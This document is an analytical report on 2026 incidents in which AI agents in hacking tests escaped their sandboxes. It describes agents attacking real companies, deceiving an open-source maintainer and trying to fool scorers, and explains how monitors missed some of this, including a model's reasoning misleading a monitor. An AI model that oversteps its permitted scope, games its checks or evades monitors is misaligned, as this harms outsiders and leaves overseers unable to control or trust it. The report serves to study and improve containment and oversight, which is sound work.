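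No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. They used the internet connection they had been given. The open internet also let agents help each other, as the package service had done at OpenAI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of scope were therefore not independent, and the rate of 9 in 43 (21 per cent) is a rough guide at best.

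According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute said in its report that the episode was the clearest example it had seen of an agent acting against a real person in a sustained and potentially deceptive way without specific instructions. The word "potentially" is fair because the institute could not tell how far the agent understood that the people were real.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who suspected that the developers' earlier disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful products. Advertising is an unlikely motive for the institute, which sells no model and was reporting its own mistake.

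### Weighing the institute's explanations

The institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law. Two of them were deliberate choices by the institute, to turn off the classifiers and to allow internet access. Willison thought the combination made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

The permissions were certainly necessary for the incident, because the agents could not have contacted anyone without the internet connection. But all seven models had much the same freedom, and the agents stayed in scope in 112 of the 122 runs, so the permissions don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the rest. Five of the models had no incidents, but they shared only 44 runs, about nine each. A model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of completing nine runs without one (0.79^9). The test is therefore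 only weak evidence that any particular one of the five is safe, though it is good evidence about Mythos 5.

The task also made agents more likely to go out of scope. It was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage solutions that are more creative and more likely to break the rules, which is consistent with what happened at OpenAI. However, some agents in the UK test went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so a correct prompt would probably have prevented only some of the incidents.

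The institute had also made its decision about internet access earlier, with weaker models in mind. A bank that hires a red team signs new rules of engagement for each test, so somebody has to review the permissions each time. When an evaluator reuses a configuration, nobody has to review the permissions unless the evaluator requires it.

The institute had not told the agents to avoid contacting or deceiving people, or set any limits on their use of the internet. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. This makes "unsanctioned" a slightly awkward word for what the agents did, since nobody had written down what was sanctioned. Red-team clients often allow testers to deceive their employees, and they can agree to this on behalf of their own organisation, but nobody had agreed to it on behalf of the open-source project. A competent human tester would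 have known this without being told in a contract.

### Telling an agent the facts and telling it to stop

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute later investigated whether better information would have stopped the agent (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In long runs, when an agent's record grows too long for the model to read at once, the software routinely replaces it with a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. Another program imitated the internet's replies, so nothing reached real people.

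The edits added evidence that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope, after about four edits it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue with the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

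They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent).

Järviniemi and colleagues rightly present those three cases as a worrying failure, but the drop from every sample to 12 per cent is just as informative. A long list of facts that would lead any tester to stop had no visible effect on the attacks, while an explicit order stopped most of them. The model seems to have been much better at obeying a limit than at inferring one. Anthropic's replays of the Irregular incidents suggest the same of Opus 4.7, which responded to a notice forbidding access but hardly at all to evidence that the company was real.

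The 12 per cent comes from only 25 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. An evaluator would also normally put a prohibition in the prompt, before the agent had a plan, but here it appeared in a summary that still described the plan. In at least one sample, the model noticed the contradiction and had to decide which part to follow. A clear rule at the start might work better, though its effect might fade over a long run, as the effect of the scope reminders in Anthropic's experiments did within a few turns.

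Other models had a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

Of the seven models, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the samples. The researchers suspect this was partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test, so the result isn't firm evidence that newer models respect scope better. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour to mean much.

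The models' written reasoning helps explain why facts had so little effect. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs where it attacked contained any explicit thought about harming real people. Mythos 5 also drew conclusions that didn't follow. For example, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

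The institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings while each wrote its own analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The institute is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

### Instructions as a form of containment

The most encouraging evidence for written rules is the fall, by up to a factor of 100, that OpenAI saw when it repeated its July test with the instructions and software from its public products. The instructions and software changed at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the wording.

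Agents can also ignore instructions. The prompt in OpenAI's original test limited them to the intended vulnerability, but many attacked Hugging Face knowing that this was outside their task.

Suppose the institute had prohibited attacks on outsiders, and each of the nine Mythos 5 runs had then had a 12 per cent chance of attacking them anyway. The institute would expect about one run to do so, and the chance of at least one would be about 68 per cent (1 − 0.88^9). These figures are only illustrative, because the real runs differed from the simulated one and influenced each other. One run would be a large improvement on nine, but no evaluator would accept a firewall that failed this often.

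Written scope is still worth having, mainly because it takes so little effort. For the UK test, a few sentences might have been enough, telling the agent to attack only listed addresses, use the internet only to read and to download tools, create no accounts, contact nobody, and stop and report if the task appeared to need anything else. A list of permitted targets is safer than a list of prohibitions because the evaluator doesn't have to anticipate every harmful action. It would also have addressed the agent's mistake about the open-source project, since the project would not have been on the list.

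Clear rules also make the results easier to interpret. The prompts in Anthropic's own incidents set no scope, so the company had to argue at length about what its models should have inferred. If an agent breaks a rule it has read and acknowledged, what it should have known is much less open to dispute.

A rule against attacking strangers shouldn't lower a model's score on a practice network unless it also makes the model hold back against legitimate targets. Evaluators can check for this by running some tasks on a sealed network with and without the rule. Such a rule is a more serious problem in a test of what a model would choose to do without being told.

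### What a human tester has to lose

Besides the document, the law and the risk of losing accreditation restrain a professional tester. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison for the basic offence, so testers need the client's permission to work legally. A tester who exceeds that permission can also lose the accreditation that schemes such as CBEST require. The Iowa case alarmed other testers because two people with a signed letter still spent time in jail.

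An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, and the evaluator will delete its sandbox at the end of the run whatever the agent does. It has only the tendencies it learned in training, which include some reluctance to do harm and also a strong habit of finishing tasks, because training rewarded it for finishing them.

Evaluators could try to give the agent a reason to stay in scope by announcing that any out-of-scope action will bring a score of zero. The NSA set a similar rule for human attackers in its 2017 exercise, where altering the scoring software's other files meant an immediate ban. With agents, this could backfire, because a penalty deters only an agent that expects to be caught, and such an agent may try to avoid detection instead. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, so they put most of their effort into learning how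 to fool it.

Human testers probably stay in scope from day to day less because they fear punishment than because they know who the client is and can ask questions. The leg-up in TIBER-EU may be the easiest part of that relationship to copy. An evaluator could let a stuck agent request a hint, supply it automatically, and record the result as a solution with help, much as Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for the smaller steps of a task. The agent could then ask for help at the point where the agents of 2026 tended to start looking elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this would reduce attempts to leave.

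### What the institute changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October it reported that it had made the changes it had promised, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing that week.

Internet access used to be the default on the cyber ranges, but now it must be justified for each test. The institute also committed to detailed network controls for the ranges, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. These controls are the most important reform because they would have worked whatever the agent believed about the maintainer. Requiring a justification also gives staff a reason to reconsider whether each test needs internet access, although it will achieve little if they start copying the justification from one test to the next.

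The institute is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks should catch the error in the July prompts. They won't stop an agent from exceeding its remit when the task is solvable, so the institute also wants designers to assume that a capable model may overstep, and to limit in advance what it could do. The last measure is to monitor tests as they run.

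The institute's August post named the lack of prohibitions in the prompt as one of the causes, but none of its three lessons was to add them. Those priorities are defensible, because AISI (2026) stated in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and a prompt can't do that. But a network rule that allows downloads from a public website may also let some harmful requests through, and the agent's instructions may be the only limit on those requests until a monitor reacts.

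## Detecting a containment break and stopping the test

Network limits and written instructions can both fail, so evaluators also need to detect a containment break and stop the run. In most of the 2026 incidents, agents had been active outside the test for days or months before anyone noticed.

### Where the evidence appears

Traffic at the boundary is usually the clearest sign of a containment break, because an agent can't affect a distant computer without sending it data. An NSA analyst discovered agent.btz by noticing its attempts to send signals out of a closed network. The GQ malware farm sent all unapproved traffic to a sink server, which blocked and recorded it. An AI evaluator could put a similar server at the edge of a sandbox.

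Sensors on individual computers can record new accounts, changes in a user's privileges and unexpected programs. A hacking test is supposed to produce such events on the practice targets, so the useful sensors are on machines that aren't targets, such as the computer running the sandbox or a package service. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began adding these sensors across its research machines.

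OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys such as a fake password or an unused account. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so any contact raises an alarm. But on a practice network full of planted weaknesses, an agent may reasonably mistake a tripwire for part of the exercise. Tripwires are more informative outside the permitted targets, where an agent that uses one has already exceeded the limits of the test.

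A network log shows that a machine contacted a website. The transcript can help explain why, but the agent writes much of it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide cheating from the scorer, although none of the observed attempts changed the logs that OpenAI's monitors read. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, considers current agents relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour but recommends that developers treat transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them. The July attack supports this advice, because the secrets the agents read on OpenAI's systems included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

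Complaints from outside are the least dependable signal of a containment break. GQ's staff learned from a blacklist that one of their test messages had caused trouble, but none of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had detected Anthropic's models. At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left, so several break-ins may have gone unreported. Some intrusions also leave little to notice. Gemini took no information from the three companies it entered, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

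A victim who notices an attack may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing who had attacked it. An evaluator that needs the live internet could send all test traffic from IP addresses publicly registered in its name, with a contact for complaints. This would help only until an agent began working from other systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

Cyber ranges and malware laboratories combine these signals with knowledge of what should be happening. The control staff in the NSA's exercise could ask the attackers or the student teams about a strange event. Malware analysts can compare a sample's traffic with traffic from earlier runs. Fantasm also ended suspicious runs automatically. Few AI evaluators had equivalents of these methods in July 2026.

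### How long the breaks lasted

The table compares the breaks for which enough dates are public. The September case happened during training, not a hacking test, but it shows how OpenAI's newer monitoring performed.

| Incident | First outside contact | First alert | Who noticed | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 26 May, and again on 8 July after the repair | 27 June, when the run continued; then 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping tests about 5.5 hours after the July alert |
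| Anthropic, tests by Irregular | January | 23 July | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Runs had already ended; Anthropic halted testing the same day |
| Google, test by Irregular | May | Google knew by late July | Unclear | Gemini stopped by itself, according to Google |
| UK institute | 25 July (first out-of-scope action) | 28 July | The institute's security team | Within about an hour |
| OpenAI, training run | Weekend of 19 September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring system | About 2.5 hours after the alert |

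The dates in the table make OpenAI and Anthropic look better than they should. A team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access a month before the first alert listed, and Anthropic's July search missed the January run.

In the summer cases, most of the delay came before anyone responded. About 281 hours passed between the agents' first outside contact on 8 July and the time OpenAI began stopping the tests, and only 5.5 of those hours (2 per cent) came after the alert of 19 July. The UK institute's agents were outside the scope for about three days before a shutdown that took an hour. A faster shutdown would have shortened either period very little.

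During those 5.5 hours, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host computer and created an administrator account. One agent captured the flag for its assigned task at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

In September, by contrast, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, according to an OpenAI account that Rein cites, but the model kept running for more than two hours after that.

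### Why attack alarms fail on a practice network

A company can treat an attempt to steal a password as suspicious, but the agent in a hacking test is supposed to steal passwords. An alarm that looks for attacks will therefore go off even when the test is working properly. Irregular says that existing monitors and most classifiers flag most of its models' legitimate attacks.

Even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because real containment breaks are so rare. In its July search of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six that had attacked real organisations. A monitor that caught 99 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good ones would catch about six bad runs (0.99 × 6 = 5.94) and raise about 1,410 false alarms (0.01 × 141,000), so only about one alarm in 240 would be real. If each alarm took an hour to check, a single reviewer would need about 35 working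 weeks.

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good run in 23,500. That rate is hard to achieve when a run contains many actions, because each action is another chance for a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flagged one action in a thousand would raise at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of 1,000-action runs (1 − 0.999^1000).

People who check many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false positives and left the tasks in use.

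A rule based on where traffic goes avoids most of this difficulty. An agent on a sealed range can attack its targets aggressively without contacting anything outside, so the monitor only has to check whether traffic is going somewhere forbidden, not whether an action is an attack. If faulty software settings caused one false alarm in every 100,000 runs, Anthropic's 141,000 runs would produce between one and two false alarms, alongside the six real ones.

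That figure is only an example, and for it to hold, an evaluator would have to turn off automatic updates and other background traffic. The rule also has to cover every machine. In two of Irregular's tests, only the practice targets could reach the internet, so a monitor on the agent's machine would have missed their connections.

A package service needs a narrower version of the rule because some of its outside connections are legitimate. The monitor has to compare the service's outgoing traffic with a list of approved software libraries. The first website that OpenAI's agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, so this check could have raised an alarm three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

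Checking where traffic goes is least useful when a test allows access to the open internet. The UK institute's agents could legitimately download tools from GitHub, and one attacked a project on the same site. A monitor would have had to distinguish downloading from creating accounts, posting messages and submitting code. Blocking the last three would be reasonable in most tests, but a monitor can't always recognise them without decrypting the traffic.

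### Searching half a billion transcripts

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. It has not said how large the sample was. A random 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^6) of including at least one of the six bad runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

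The July search covered every run in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. An AI agent did much of the searching, and Anthropic identified all three incidents by the day after the search started. The earliest dated from April, so a similar search after each round of testing could have exposed the open connection months earlier.

Because the search was done quickly, it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in them. Even an accurate monitor can't flag a transcript it isn't given, so an evaluator needs a complete list of runs before relying on a search that finds nothing.

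Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to hacking, training tasks, and the logs of subagents (agents launched by other agents). A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

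The search is good evidence that Anthropic had not missed many serious cases. It is weaker evidence that no others exist, because Anthropic already knew about the four that the search found again and may have designed the search around them. The second stage also relied on a model's judgement, which another model's reasoning can mislead.

The first stage resembles a destination rule, but it flagged more than a million transcripts for every run in which the agent is known to have attacked someone. A transcript can contain a web address that the agent never contacted, and some of the tasks may have allowed internet use. A log of connections from a sealed network would be much more selective. It would also suit smaller evaluators. The Next Web doubted that many other developers could search transcripts on Anthropic's scale.

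### Testing monitors on the incidents

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The new sandbox-escape monitor, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. But Anthropic built that monitor in response to these incidents, so they are an easy test. Testing it on the UK or Hugging Face transcripts would better show how it handles unfamiliar cases.

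The cyber classifiers would have prevented the harm, but they would also have prevented the test by stopping all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens. The instructions probably triggered them by describing a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the internet.

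Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "auto mode" in which an agent works without asking permission for every step. This mode uses a more selective classifier, which would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag task, which the classifier had instructions not to block.

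In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company when it was blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Ending the run is safer than blocking single actions, because a persistent agent can keep looking for one that gets through.

Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the actions have taken place. It uses another Claude model to flag suspicious actions and a second filter to check the flags. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions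 and results, it flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions.

Always removing the reasoning would not work either, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model identified the harm in its reasoning. An evaluator could apply the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate any run that either check flags. This would probably catch more incidents, though it would also raise more false alarms.

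A destination rule has an advantage here because it applies however the agent justifies its actions. Mythos 5 believed the internet was simulated, but that didn't change where its traffic went.

### Who stops the test, and how quickly

In OpenAI's new procedure, a monitor reads the models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

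This rule makes stopping the default when staff are uncertain. It would have required OpenAI's staff to pause the run they let continue on 27 June, because that alarm was clearly real.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents had discussed their plans openly for days, but it is made with hindsight, and a page alone would not have stopped the agents. It might also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents broke into on the morning of 9 July. They first obtained information from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI had on 21 July, and the company has since extended it across training runs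 and evaluations of its frontier models.

Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the attack. Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions but didn't publish its malicious software until around the 1,400th. If it worked at a steady pace, that took at least seven hours, so a person would have had plenty of time to step in. Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company. At the pace of that run, this took between 7 and 25 minutes, so someone who used the full half-hour to decide would have been too late.

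Anthropic's monitor for its own tests therefore blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts someone, without waiting for a person to act first. Automatic stopping can tolerate more false alarms than a system that pages people, because the main consequence of wrongly ending a run is having to repeat it. The hypothetical monitor's 1,410 false alarms would exhaust its reviewers, but repeating those runs would add only about 1 per cent to the cost of testing. However, the monitor may keep ending the runs with the most inventive legitimate attacks, which would make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators can check for this by reading a sample of the stopped runs.

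UK AISI had no automatic monitor designed for its test, but general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI had stopped all related evaluations, not just that run, and isolated the relevant machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. Stopping every run was sensible because the agents had been helping each other.

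OpenAI's September escape shows that deciding to stop a test is not enough if the shutdown doesn't work. Evaluators can check both the alarm and the shutdown beforehand by having a harmless program contact a forbidden address and timing how long the run takes to end. OpenAI plans regular automatic checks of its controls and is building tools that can halt every run of a particular evaluation or type of agent at once.

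A military range has control staff who supervise the exercise rather than try to win it. An AI evaluator could give one person on each shift the authority to stop a test, as the NSA's control staff could call off an attack. Preferably, this person wouldn't be responsible for finishing the test on time. One person couldn't follow hundreds of agents, but would only have to respond to alerts and decide whether stopped runs may resume. OpenAI is working on a system that ends the evaluation if nobody answers an alert after a short wait.

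## Who approves a test and who answers for a break

The organisation that runs an AI hacking test usually also decides whether the test is safe to run. US defence systems, by contrast, need approval before use from someone who doesn't operate them, and that person answers for the decision.

### How the US military authorises a system

Under the risk management framework that US government departments have long used, a system needs an authorisation to operate. An assessor who doesn't run the system checks its security controls and lists the weaknesses. A senior "authorising official" then either accepts the remaining risk in writing or refuses. The authorisation typically lasts up to three years unless the operator monitors the system continuously, and a major change can require a new decision sooner. The National Cyber Range also gets its authorisation from outside, from the intelligence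 community.

This separates the people who do the work from the person who answers for it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) makes the same division when a military unit buys cloud services. The unit is "responsible" for getting the security terms into the contract, and the authorising official is "accountable" for them.

Under rules like these, OpenAI's rebuilding of its package service in July 2026 would probably have counted as a major change. Someone would have had to explain to an official what the agents had done to the old service and why the new one was safer. Instead, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within three days of the outage.

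### Certifying a military red team

A red team attacks networks that are in use, so the military approves the team as well as the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) requires three separate decisions. The NSA evaluates whether the team can imitate an enemy with minimal risk to the department's networks, and certifies it. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, then decides whether to accredit it. The target network's authorising official must still approve each event.

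During a test on a live network, only a few "trusted agents" know what the team is doing. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and help distinguish the exercise from a real attack, much like the control team in a European bank test. Afterwards, the tested organisation has to make sure its network has been reset and report that it has. The team has to report significant staff changes, and the NSA reviews the certification standards at least once a year.

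Under the rules, an accredited team doesn't need a separate authorisation for its tool kit, because Cyber Command runs a standard process for developing the teams' tools and a department-wide risk committee oversees that process.

Certifying a red team takes a lot of work. The U.S. Coast Guard approved a red team in 2021, and the officer in charge called the path to certification "a huge hill to climb". The Department of Defense had only ten accredited red teams in September 2019, according to its Office of Inspector General.

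A certificate does not guarantee good practice either. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams’ Effectiveness* (2012) found fault with the certification process. It also found that the teams did not report their results effectively and that the organisations they tested often failed to fix or track the weaknesses. The public knows about these serious failings because an inspector general can audit a red team without being invited.

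### Who approves an AI hacking test

The public safety frameworks of AI developers are mainly about models. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI also signed a binding agreement with California when it restructured in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, one of the agreement's terms is an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Such a committee could review a model thoroughly without ever seeing the network settings used to test it.

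The UK institute comes closer to the military arrangement because its guidance makes a senior person responsible for the risk of a test. But the institute approved its own tests, including the one in July.

When a contractor runs the test, the contract is the main control. Anthropic now requires its outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation. A developer that asked to see the results of these isolation checks would provide a check on the contractor's network, but only a partly independent one, because both companies want the test to finish before the model's release.

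| Step | US military red team | AI hacking test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the testers | The NSA certifies them and Cyber Command accredits them | The developer chooses a firm or uses its own staff |
| Approving the test | The official responsible for the target network | The developer or evaluator |
| Checking the environment | An assessor who doesn't operate the system | Usually the people who operate it |
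| Reporting what happened | Compulsory reports to the military's network headquarters | Largely the developer's choice |
| Investigating a break | The inspector general can audit without an invitation | Investigators whom the developer or institute invites |

For AI capability tests, no independent party appears to check the decision to approve a test or to restart one after a failure. No public account mentions anyone outside OpenAI approving the restart on 7 July.

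Disclosure has also depended heavily on the companies. Google had known about Gemini's break-ins since July but confirmed them only in September. Outside investigators have been more useful. The group that examined the Hugging Face attack corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motive, but the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the company's response. An investigator with legal powers could have asked who approved the restart.

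### Europe's inquiry and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its expert advisers to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

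Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the advisers that the office had sent its first requests for information to the makers of the most advanced models. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged the documents insufficient.

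On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

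The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The percentage applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release. Both incidents happened during testing, so some legal experts think they fall outside the Act.

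Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support. It requires the makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

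Article 2 also denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The agents attacked real companies, but neither company running the tests had planned to involve outsiders, so this exclusion may not help the Commission.

The exemption probably protects tests of unreleased models better than tests of models that were on sale at the time. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which is close to what the exemption describes. Irregular usually tests at least one older model for comparison, so some of its runs may have used models that were already on sale.

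If the companies' reading is right, the Act regulates finished products more closely than experimental models, even though developers know less about how experimental models will behave. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists reporting serious incidents among the Act's obligations for the riskiest models, but that duty might not apply to such tests either.

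Timing may cause another dispute. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they applied during the incidents, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026.

### Two lawsuits in California

Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack are testing who is liable for an agent's actions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

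LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone's computer system without permission. It also cites a state law, in effect since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes both parts of the claim.

The newer law rules out an obvious defense, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. LASST could answer that on 27 June staff saw agents using the package service to reach other systems and let the run continue. That is good evidence of carelessness, but it is less clear that it shows knowledge of a break-in that had not yet happened. The newer law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff is LASST, not the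 company whose servers the agents entered.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A public nuisance claim suits containment breaks fairly well, because they endanger anyone within the agents' reach.

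California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and the warnings in May and June support that. Bonta said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures" (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found. Other developers' agents did attack real companies, but only OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for weeks beforehand while some of the company's staff knew.

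### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed new rules since July. They would intervene at quite different points:

- A bill from Ted Lieu and others would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.
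- Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.

An emergency shutdown would have done little to help Hugging Face, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. Auditors could have found a weak test environment earlier if they had examined it. The proposal that most directly addressed the problem came from Suhas Subramanyam, who wanted to add wording on containment to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

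*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a full House vote by 17 September. Senators were also negotiating their own bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In Britain, the reforms UK AISI completed in October cover only its own tests.

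### Should an outsider have to approve these tests?

The best argument for outside approval is that the people at risk never agreed to the test. A bank that hires a red team accepts the danger to its own systems to learn about its weaknesses. Hugging Face and the volunteer whom the UK institute's agent tried to deceive had no such choice. An evaluator can't ask for consent, because it doesn't know in advance whom an escaped agent will attack. Somebody has to consider those people's interests, and the developer is badly placed to do it because it benefits from a quick test and suffers only part of the harm from a break.

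An outsider may also question what insiders take for granted. Anthropic believed that Irregular's machines had no internet access. An assessor independent of both companies might have asked for proof.

A second check helps only if it is independent of the first. To use invented numbers, suppose an evaluator's own check misses an open connection one time in ten and an outside assessor's check misses it one time in five. If the checks are independent, both will miss it one time in 50. If the assessor only reads the evaluator's checklist, the figure stays at one in ten. An approval that consists of paperwork could therefore take a lot of work and achieve almost nothing.

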